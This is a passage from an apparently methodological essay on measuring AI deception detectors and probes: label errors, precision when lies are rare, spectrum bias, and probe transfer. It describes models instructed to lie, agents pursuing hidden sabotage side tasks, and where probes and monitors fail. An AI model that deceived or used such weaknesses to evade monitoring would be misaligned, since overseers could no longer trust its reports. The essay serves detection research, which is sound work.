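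Two features of the study make the reversal look more dramatic than it is. First, an answer that matches the wrong label cannot also match the right one, so a model that does well on these images by one set of labels will tend to do badly by the other. With only two possible labels, as in a deception benchmark, a detector's measured accuracy on mislabelled items is exactly one minus its true accuracy. Second, the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to select the suspect ImageNet images, and an image entered the corrected subset only if the workers accepted the algorithm's suggested alternative. This presumably favoured ResNet-50 and similar models, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

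Later work suggests that a high rate of label error need not change a ranking much. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied benchmarks that keep the images classifiers get wrong. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group misjudged, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A benchmark author who keeps only the transcripts that current detectors get wrong should expect a similar concentration of label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark built this way, 32% of the images that came from ImageNet had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. Scoring against corrected answers nonetheless changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

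The contrast with the invented benchmark, which has fewer wrong labels overall, comes partly from the number of possible answers. With a thousand categories, a model that misclassifies a mislabelled photograph seldom picks the same wrong category as the label, so the label error lowers most models' scores by about the same amount. A deception detector has only two possible answers, so whenever it is wrong about a mislabelled transcript, its answer matches the label and is scored as correct.

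### What a confidence interval leaves out

A report on the example detector might give its precision as 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94 calculated from its 100 flags. The interval estimates how much the measured precision would vary if the author wrote more transcripts in the same way and made the same kinds of labelling mistakes. It does not account for the error those mistakes introduce. With the illustrative error rates, true precision is at most 0.76, so the whole interval is too high.

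A larger benchmark makes this worse. With 100 times as many transcripts, the interval would shrink to about 0.894 to 0.906, while the true precision would still be between 0.56 and 0.76. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise states that collecting more training data does not reduce the bias from label errors.

The range should account for uncertainty about *a* and *b*, which authors seldom know precisely. Obradović calculates the bounds for every plausible pair of error rates and keeps all the values that any pair allows. If the invented benchmark's author knew only that *a* lay between 0.10 and 0.34 and *b* between 0.05 and 0.13, true precision could be anything from 0.56 to 1.00.

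How much label error matters depends on how the detector will be used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. One is that a detector will be a useful tool among several, which requires only a moderate signal. The other is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. These confident claims leave very little room for label error. If 5% of the items under each label were mislabeled, a detector that matched every label in the benchmark would have a measured precision of 1.00 but a true precision of 0.95, because it would also match the author's mistakes.

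## Whether scores on constructed items carry over to real outputs

If an audit found every label in the invented benchmark to be correct, the detector's recall of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.10 would be accurate for those 200 transcripts. But a developer wants to know how the detector will do in ordinary use, where presumably far fewer than half of transcripts contain lies, and those lies may not resemble the ones the author staged.

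### How rarity lowers precision

Precision falls when lies are rare, even if the detector works exactly as well as it did on the benchmark. Let *r* be recall, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the prevalence of lies. Among *N* transcripts there are πN lies, of which the detector flags rπN. There are (1 − π)N honest transcripts, of which it flags f(1 − π)N. Dividing the flagged lies by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

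precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

| Prevalence of lies | Transcripts | Lies flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 90 of 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 90 of 100 | 990 | 0.083 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 90 of 100 | 9,990 | 0.009 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a transcript contains a lie by r/f, which is 9 here. On the benchmark, even odds become 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, odds of 1 to 999 become 9 to 999. At the stricter threshold described at the start, the detector flagged 60 lies and two honest transcripts, so the multiplier is 30. Precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 2.9%, but the detector would miss 40% of the lies.

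To keep both precision and recall at 0.90 when one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector can flag at most about one honest transcript in 10,000. A benchmark with 100 honest transcripts is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the detector flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 honest transcripts with no flags.

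A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the last row of the table, someone who read the 10,080 flagged transcripts would find 90 of the 100 lies without reading the other 89,920. The reading would take about 5,000 hours at half an hour per transcript, which might be worthwhile if a missed lie could be catastrophic. But a system that paused the model at every flag would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

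Detectors of human lies also perform poorly on imbalanced data. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined 25 years of results from software that classifies people's statements as truthful or deceptive. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies and 83.6% when 90% of the statements belong to one class. In the second case, always choosing the larger class would be 90% accurate.

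A developer also needs a figure for prevalence to use the formula, and often nobody has one. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) noted that researchers had concentrated on detecting fake reviews and had hardly measured how common they were. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the natural rate of strategic deception by AI systems might even be zero at present.

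### Easy cases and hard cases

The formula treats recall and the false positive rate as fixed, but both are averages over the lies and honest transcripts in the benchmark, so a different mixture will change them.

Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. A blood test might separate people with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers almost perfectly, then do much worse in a clinic, where the tumours are smaller and the patients without cancer have other illnesses with similar symptoms. Later reviews of diagnostic studies, including one by Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues in 1999, found that comparing clear cases with healthy controls tended to inflate accuracy.

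The invented benchmark could have the same fault. Suppose 80 of its lies and 80 of its honest transcripts are easy cases, and 20 of each are hard. A hard lie might be a misleading half-truth, and a hard honest transcript might contain fiction or a sincere mistake.

| | In the benchmark | Flagged | Share flagged | Share of its class in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy lies | 80 | 78 | 0.975 | 20% |
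| Hard lies | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Easy honest transcripts | 80 | 2 | 0.025 | 60% |
| Hard honest transcripts | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 40% |

With the weights in the last column, recall in ordinary use is 0.20 × 0.975 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.675, and the false positive rate is 0.60 × 0.025 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.175. If one transcript in 100 is deceptive, precision is 3.75%, less than half the 8.3% that a developer would predict from the benchmark.

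According to Loconte and colleagues, 63.7% of reports on human lies examined outright fabrication, although people more often slip a false detail into a mostly true account. Lie detection was also 5.7 percentage points more accurate in studies that told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check each statement than in studies with verifiable facts, such as what happened in a video. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie separates liars from truth-tellers more cleanly than real life does. The studies also differ in many other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

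Spectrum bias can also make a benchmark understate how well a detector does in ordinary use. This may happen if an author deliberately collects the transcripts that are hardest for detectors to classify.

### Cues left by the writer

A constructed item can contain a clue to its label that is unrelated to the behaviour. The best-known demonstration comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make the data, researchers gave crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence of each kind.

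Gururangan and colleagues documented the workers' writing habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she was "not" taking money for them. For a sentence that might or might not be true, a worker added a purpose, that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. They also trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It predicted the labels well, even though the labels describe how each sentence relates to its caption.

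A researcher can run the same test on a deception benchmark by training a classifier on the system prompts alone, or on the model's answers alone, and measuring how well it predicts the labels. If it does well without any way to compare what the model said with what it believed, a high detector score on that benchmark is weak evidence of lie detection. If it does no better than chance, that suggests the part of the item it saw doesn't give away the label, but other parts may still contain cues.

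The problem remains when language models write the items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers shown only half of each item also did well on model-written data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares patterns. A detector that relies on these patterns could therefore do well on two generated benchmarks that seem independent, but lose that advantage on real outputs.

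### Paid fake reviews and suspected ones

Hotel reviews offer the closest comparison between staged and natural deception. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 people a dollar each to imagine they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a favourable fake review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. They added 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, chosen to match the fakes in length. Their best classifier was nearly 90% accurate, while three students who judged 160 of the reviews got between 53% and 62% right.

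The fake reviews are reliably labeled because the researchers paid people to write them. But Loconte and colleagues point out that all the fake reviews came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and all the genuine ones from TripAdvisor, so a classifier could succeed by telling the two groups of writers apart. About a quarter of the reports in their survey used these reviews.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) describes how a classifier trained on an enlarged version of the data learned to associate the word "Chicago" strongly with fake reviews. People who imagine a visit tend to name the city, while people who went there name specific places. This real difference between the two groups helped a simple word-based classifier reach 86.3% accuracy, but it would be less useful against a hotel manager who fakes reviews and knows the building well. Lai and colleagues acknowledge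 that the task is a constrained case that may differ from malicious deception.

In 2013, Arjun Mukherjee and colleagues tried similar classifiers on reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden as suspected fakes, and accuracy was much lower. This may be because real fakes are harder to detect than paid ones. But Yelp does not know who wrote a dishonest review, so its filter may hide genuine reviews and miss skilful fakes, and those wrong labels would also lower accuracy. Because the deception and the quality of the labels both changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

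Another way to look for artefacts is to give liars and truth-tellers the same task. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. Classifiers that did well on other collections scored near chance on these arguments, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes came largely from artefacts of data collection. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that those successes don't carry over to arguments written on request. Such arguments may leave fewer traces than lies about where one was last night, so the classifiers could fail here and still respond to some genuine signs of deceit elsewhere.

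### Human lies inside and outside the laboratory

Some evidence on human lies suggests that laboratory results can carry over to other settings. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond's 2014 meta-analysis found little sign that people's lies become harder to detect outside the usual laboratory conditions. Loconte and colleagues likewise found no general drop in accuracy on realistic data. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimate accuracy of 83.1% on naturally occurring online data and 80.5% on data from online experiments.

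Those two figures don't cleanly test whether scores carry over, because the labels on natural data are usually inferred. For example, a court transcript might be labeled according to the verdict, and a classifier that predicts verdicts would then look like a lie detector.

In the same analysis, classifiers were an average of 4.7 points less accurate when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The average drop is modest, but some classifiers fail completely. In earlier work that Loconte and colleagues cite, classifiers trained to recognise deceptive opinions failed on deceptive statements about people's intentions. Fewer than a quarter of the models in the survey had been tested on an independent dataset.

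Findings about people may also not carry over to language models. A person who lies in an experiment and later to an employer has the same memory and habits of speech both times, but a language model instructed to lie may work quite differently internally from one that deceives a user without being told to.

### When a probe detects the instruction

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested what probes learn from instructed lies. Kumar used system prompts to tell four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. Probes trained on the resulting activations had a ROC AUC of at least 0.998.

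In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the models gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. On the largest model, the probes' ROC AUC was 1.000 for the cases where it had given a false answer and 0.998 for those where it had not. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the state that the deceptive prompt puts the model in, whether or not a lie follows. That state could be an intention to deceive, or the probes may just detect the type of prompt. The near-perfect scores therefore give little reason to expect the probes to work when nobody has told the model to lie.

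Checking the text for writers' cues would not have exposed this. Kumar also trained a classifier on word frequencies, and its ROC AUC works out to about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.48 for the largest, close to chance. The useful signal was in the activations, which also reflect the system prompt.

Probes on the largest model fell to chance when it wrote like a pirate, a poet or Shakespeare. Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary answers plus four of the eight styles, and their average ROC AUC on the other four was 0.983. Variety in the training data helped, although the lies in the new styles still came from the same kind of instruction.

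A stricter test gives the honest and dishonest answers the same prompt. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built a dataset of 8,916 responses for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) by having three models answer questions as a helpful assistant and as characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For example, the assistant says the 1969 Moon landing was real, while a conspiracy theorist says the government filmed it in Hollywood. Both answers are in the model's own words, but the system prompt alone is enough to tell them apart. So the researchers also placed both answers under the character's prompt and scored the probes again.

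In one added test, obeying an instruction means giving a wrong answer. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows the format, and the right answer, "(13)", breaks it. The table gives ROC AUC for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
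| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A ROC AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe trained on DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest replies to the same conversations, still worked when the prompt changed, presumably because the prompt alone never distinguished honest from dishonest replies in its training data. But it failed the obedience test almost completely. In its training data, honest replies repeat what the system prompt says and dishonest ones contradict it, so the probe may have learned to treat any departure from the prompt as a lie.

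Part of the failure under a shared prompt could come from how the benchmark defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. A probe that follows the current character's beliefs would flag a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round, and the benchmark would count that as a false alarm. This difference in definition cannot explain the results of the obedience test, where no character believes that 7 + 6 is 11.

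The new probe passed partly because von Klinski and colleagues trained it on cases where the instructions required a wrong answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. Even so, passing several such tests does not guarantee transfer. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two others like it, yet scored 0.171 when both answers shared the character's prompt. Some other cue, not yet identified, must have caused the low score.

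The experiment is still artificial. System prompts created the characters, each exchange was one question with a one-sentence answer, and the true answers under the character's prompt were ones the model had written as an assistant.

### From one kind of lie to another

A probe that transfers well between topics may still transfer badly between kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. *Rift* warns that the probe may have recognised the template shared by all the lies, so changing the topic was not a demanding test.

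Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on data that included 1,000 DolusChat replies, then tested it on a different kind of lie, using four sets from Liars' Bench in which the models had generated the lies themselves. The table shows results for Mistral Small, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Test set | What the model lies about | ROC AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
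| Convincing Game | Itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Harm Pressure Choice | The answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Harm Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows dangerous information | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The third row shows why recall alone can mislead. The probe flagged 76% of the lies, but its ROC AUC of 0.31 means it generally gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A developer who tested it only on lies would have thought it worked fairly well.

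In the last row, the probe was wrong so consistently that reversing its output would have given a ROC AUC of 0.87. The activations therefore contained useful information, as the probes trained on each set's own labels had suggested. But a developer would need some correctly labelled lies of this type to discover that the output needed reversing.

Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents false denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to simple fabrications. The obedience test suggests another explanation. Safety training teaches models not to help with weapons, so a model that denies knowing how to make one is behaving as its developers want. A probe that scores obedience as honesty would rank the denial as honest. Neither study tests this explanation directly. The effect was weaker on another model, Gemma 2 27B, where the corresponding ROC AUC was 0.35.

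No single choice of training lies worked best on every test set. Examples of omission worked best for both harm-pressure sets at this depth, examples of fabrication worked best for the Convincing Game, and adding no DolusChat examples worked best for Gender Secret. The full mixture was never best. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, so the exact ranking matters less than the lack of a consistent best choice.

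*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 2,000 probes. The design of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the choice of training data or layer. Selecting the best one probe for all kinds of deception raised ROC AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while selecting the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Selecting a probe for each kind would also help only a developer who knows in advance what kind of deception to expect.

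Some of this failure may be avoidable. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), researchers trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They searched for a small set of patterns in the role-play activations that would also work on the new tasks. With 8 to 15 of these patterns, a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new task. The role-play data therefore contained the information needed for transfer, but the researchers needed labelled examples from the new task to choose the right patterns.

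### From scripted text to a model's own actions

Many probes learn from off-policy text, meaning text that the model under study did not write. Text that the model generated itself is called on-policy. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues formally that a fixed set of off-policy responses cannot, in general, determine a model's failure rate on its on-policy responses. For example, if a benchmark contains no evasive answers but the model often evades, analyzing the benchmark cannot show how a detector handles evasions. The argument does not establish how much off-policy and on-policy results differ in practice.

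Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that it can be small. Their transcripts come from 28 sources, and about three-quarters are items from existing datasets with an added question and answer. No model they studied wrote more than 3% of the transcripts.

They tested the probes on agents that worked through computer tasks and wrote their own reasoning and commands. Some agents had only an ordinary task. Others also had instructions to carry out a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each tool call, the test worked as follows:

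1. The researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for.
2. They inserted the answer "Yes" and then, separately, "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores.
3. A model judge labelled each action by the task it served. Steps from the first hidden-task action onwards counted as positive.
4. Earlier steps by the same agents, and all steps by agents with only an ordinary task, counted as negative.

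The best probe had a ROC AUC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where one type of probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3.

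This is a better test than many because the negative steps include harmless ones taken before the agent acts on its hidden task. The agent has its instructions from the start, so a probe that only recognised the instructions would flag those steps too. The result therefore suggests that these probes, apparently unlike Kumar's, respond to what the agent has done.

Larger and more varied training data may explain why these probes transferred so much better than those of Moustafa and colleagues. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000. But the two studies also differ in their models, probe designs and questions, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference in transfer came from the data.

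The agents choose their own words and actions, but the sabotage is still staged because someone told each agent to do it. On BashArena's long tasks, a general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers adapted it to the test and asked whether the agent had taken "actions towards a hidden side task". A company that monitors ordinary work does not know what form misconduct will take, so it may have to use the general question.

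The false positive rate could also differ in ordinary use, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold so that exactly 1% of the negative steps in the test episodes exceeded it. Even if the rate stayed at 1%, a session of 50 honest steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms were independent. If one session in 1,000 involved sabotage and the probe caught every case, only about 0.25% of flagged sessions would contain sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

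A further test comes closer to natural behaviour, because models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive subjects without being instructed to by researchers. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked several of these models 90 questions on such subjects many times and collected both truthful and false answers. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe had a ROC AUC of at least 0.98.

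The result is good evidence that a probe trained mostly on scripts can respond to something a model learned in ordinary development, because nobody staged these falsehoods. A Claude model labeled the answers by judging whether each one was false. A model sometimes answers the same question truthfully, which suggests that it knows the facts, but the judge did not establish what the model believed when it gave the false answer.

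The test also included only answers the judge was confident about. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how confident it was that the answer contained a falsehood, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 90 or below 10. A monitor in ordinary use would also have to handle the half-true and evasive answers in between.

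## Study designs that check the labels and estimate performance on real outputs

Two people can settle some doubts about author-fixed labels in a few days by checking a sample of a benchmark's labels. Finding out how many real lies a detector misses can take thousands of hours, so researchers usually have to estimate the number indirectly.

### Auditing a random subset

In the smallest useful audit, a program picks transcripts at random from those with the same label, and two outsiders label each one separately. As in Im's study, the outsiders see the facts of each case but not the author's label or notes on what the item was built to show. The draw is random because a reviewer who picks the transcripts, as the first reviewer in the calculator study did, may pick unusually hard or easy ones.

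Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen labels are all correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate were 5%, the probability of finding no errors in 60 randomly chosen transcripts would be 0.95^60, or about 0.046. An audit of 60 transcripts that finds no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

| Labels checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
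|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even ten transcripts are worth checking. If a third of the labels were wrong, as may be the case for the Harm Pressure lies, ten random transcripts would all be labeled correctly less than 2% of the time. An audit that finds errors gives a looser upper limit on the error rate. Three errors in 60 transcripts suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

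The invented benchmark has 100 transcripts with each label, so a clean audit of 60 would put the upper limit at three wrong labels in that hundred. The 5% limit applies to further transcripts the author might make in the same way, and it assumes that errors occur independently. If the author wrote all 100 from five templates, auditing 60 is closer to making five independent checks of the author's method.

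Transcripts should be drawn separately for each label because the two error rates, *a* for "deceptive" labels and *b* for "honest" ones, affect precision and recall differently. If 60 transcripts drawn from all 200 contained no errors, up to 5% of the labels, or ten, could still be wrong. All ten could be in the "deceptive" half, where the error rate would then be 10%. The problem is worse in an unbalanced benchmark. With 950 honest transcripts and 50 deceptive ones, a random sample of 60 would include about three deceptive ones, too few for a useful estimate of the error rate among the labels on which recall depends.

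If audits of 60 transcripts with each label found no errors, they would considerably narrow the range of possible true scores for the detector in the running example. If neither label's error rate exceeds 5%, the detector's true precision and recall on the benchmark are both between 0.85 and 0.95, regardless of how its mistakes are related to the author's. At five minutes a transcript, each outside auditor would need ten hours. Shuffling the 120 transcripts together would prevent auditors from guessing a label from its neighbours.

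The calculation assumes that the outsiders recognise every wrong label. If they catch only four in five, the limit rises from 5% to about 6%. If they share the author's mistake, as five careful readers probably would with Gemini's claim to be Qwen, an audit of any size will miss it. When the two outsiders disagree, the author should report the disagreement separately from the errors, because the transcript may have no single right label.

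### More items or more raters

For contested properties such as flattery, two outside raters are too few to show how opinion is divided. A researcher with a fixed budget then has to choose between more items and more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google Research's work on this choice, and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

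The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of subjective material, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and 2,000 tweets about jobs with five raters each. The simulator generates ratings for two models that differ in quality, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05). The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to find which combinations detected the difference most reliably.

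The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. The best way to divide the ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the measure was only whether a model matched the majority vote, but adding raters helped more when the measure took account of the whole range of opinion. With a suitable division, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, while a poor division could give unreliable results even with more ratings.

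A short calculation shows why the measure matters. Suppose N items each get K ratings, and a researcher wants the average rating. Its variance is:

σ²(items)/N + σ²(raters)/(N × K)

The first term comes from differences between items and the second from differences between raters. If the budget fixes N × K, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when K is 1, so an average is most precise with one rating on each of as many items as possible. But a study with one rating per item can't measure how much people disagree about that item.

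Earlier studies disagree on whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. Much of the conflict probably arises because the first study could compare only one rating with two and the studies used different measures.

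A study may also need more raters than a simple simulation suggests, because a real rater judges many items and brings the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included this in its simulations and found that significant results required a larger budget. In one comparison, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity comments.

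None of these studies examined how to catch an author's mistakes. If a label has a right answer, it is better to check many items with few raters each, and the audit needs a second outsider only when the first disagrees with the author, to help work out which of them is wrong. If the label is contested, spreading 1,000 ratings over all 200 transcripts in the invented benchmark would give each transcript five raters, which Korn and Welty's results suggest is often too few. Having twelve raters label a random 80 transcripts would take only 960 ratings and reveal more about the disagreement.

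### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs

Somebody has to label real outputs to measure how well the detector works in ordinary use. Suppose again that a developer has 100,000 real outputs, one in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector works as well on them as it did on the benchmark.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

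The developer knows only the totals for flagged and unflagged outputs. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain one lie on average, so it is better to sample the flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weight the results by the size of each group. If a share *s* of the flagged sample and a share *u* of the unflagged sample are lies, the estimates are:

precision = s

recall = 10,080s / (10,080s + 89,920u)

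Adeniji and colleagues used this method to estimate how many silent overrides their rule had missed. Thirty events from each group were enough because the behaviour was common even among the unflagged events.

Estimating precision requires checking only flagged outputs. A reader who checked 1,000 of them would expect to find about nine lies, which gives a precision of 0.9% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.7%. Finding three lies in 300 flags would already show that precision was below 3%, and many developers would not need to know more.

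Recall also depends on the ten lies among the 89,920 unflagged outputs, or about one in 9,000. If the developer reads 1,000 unflagged outputs, about nine times in ten the sample will contain no lies and the estimated recall will be 1.00. If the sample contains one lie, the estimate drops to 0.50, because that lie represents about 90 across all the unflagged outputs. Neither estimate is near the true recall of 0.90. Finding no lies is also consistent with about 270 missed ones, so recall could be as low as 0.25.

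Even with the 90 caught lies already known, the developer would have to read about 11,000 unflagged outputs and find no lies in them to show that recall is at least 0.80. At half an hour each, that would take 5,500 hours. The attempt would also fail about three times in four, because the sample would usually include at least one of the ten lies the detector missed.

Small labelling errors make recall even harder to estimate. If readers mistook one honest output in 1,000 for a lie, they would count about 90 extra lies in the unflagged group and ten in the flagged group. Estimated recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, even if they read all 100,000 outputs. Readers of real agent sessions are unlikely to be that accurate, given that the two annotators in the TraceDance study jointly confirmed only 84 of 100 cases.

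The developer can save some effort by sampling more heavily from outputs that scored just below the threshold, where a reasonable detector's misses should be concentrated. But the lowest-scoring outputs still need some sampling, because they include any lies that the detector cannot pick up at all.

Researchers use constructed positives because staging a hundred lies takes a tiny fraction of the effort of finding a hundred real ones. If a detector catches 90 of the staged lies, its estimated recall is 0.90, with an interval of about 0.83 to 0.94. That estimate applies only to the kinds of lie the author thought to stage.

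Staged honest transcripts are much harder to justify, because real ones are plentiful. When almost every output is honest, the share of outputs flagged is very close to the false positive rate. In this example, the detector flags 10.08% of outputs and its false positive rate is 10%. The developer can measure the share flagged without labelling anything. A sensible combined study would estimate the false positive rate from ordinary use, precision from a sample of flagged outputs, and recall from constructed lies whose labels outsiders have audited.

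### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer may also want to know how common lies are. The share of outputs the detector flags is a poor estimate, about 100 times too high in this example. Epidemiologists correct the same error when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen described the standard correction in 1978.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Let *r* be recall, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the prevalence of lies. Flags come from caught lies and from false alarms on honest outputs, so the share of outputs flagged, *p*, is:

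p = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for prevalence gives:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

With p = 0.1008, r = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the answer is 0.0008/0.80, or exactly one in 1,000.

When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the measured false positive rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the developer had measured that rate as 0.09 instead of 0.10, the estimated prevalence would be 1.3%, 13 times the true value. At 0.101, the estimate would be negative. Ten flags on 100 honest transcripts are consistent with a true false positive rate of about 5% to 17%, so the invented benchmark is far too small for this use.

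*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, then tried to correct its figures for the judge's errors. For a film catalogue, the study had only three labelled titles from which to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

A weak detector also magnifies any error in the flag rate, because the correction divides by r − f. This difference is 0.80 for the detector in the running example. It is only 0.04 for a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, like the older probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on their model organisms, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 25 points in the estimated prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when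 r − f is this small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure and a way to divide the labelling effort between positive and negative items that narrows the interval.

The main assumption is that the detector has the same recall and false positive rate on real outputs as on the labelled items. If this is false, adding more labels will not correct the resulting error. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, recall fell to 0.675 and the false positive rate rose to 0.175 in ordinary use. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, the detector would then flag 17.55% of outputs, and a developer who still used the benchmark's rates would calculate a prevalence of 9.4%.

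Researchers often have to assume, without testing it, that error rates measured on labelled examples also hold for other data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which both points came from human reviewers. The labelled set contained no such pairs, and the researchers call the transfer of the error rates "a plausible but untested assumption".

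### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, which combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. It requires no assumption about how the predictions were made, so the detector can be biased in any way. For prevalence, the developer labels a random sample of the real outputs and calculates:

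prevalence = p(all) + [y(sample) − p(sample)]

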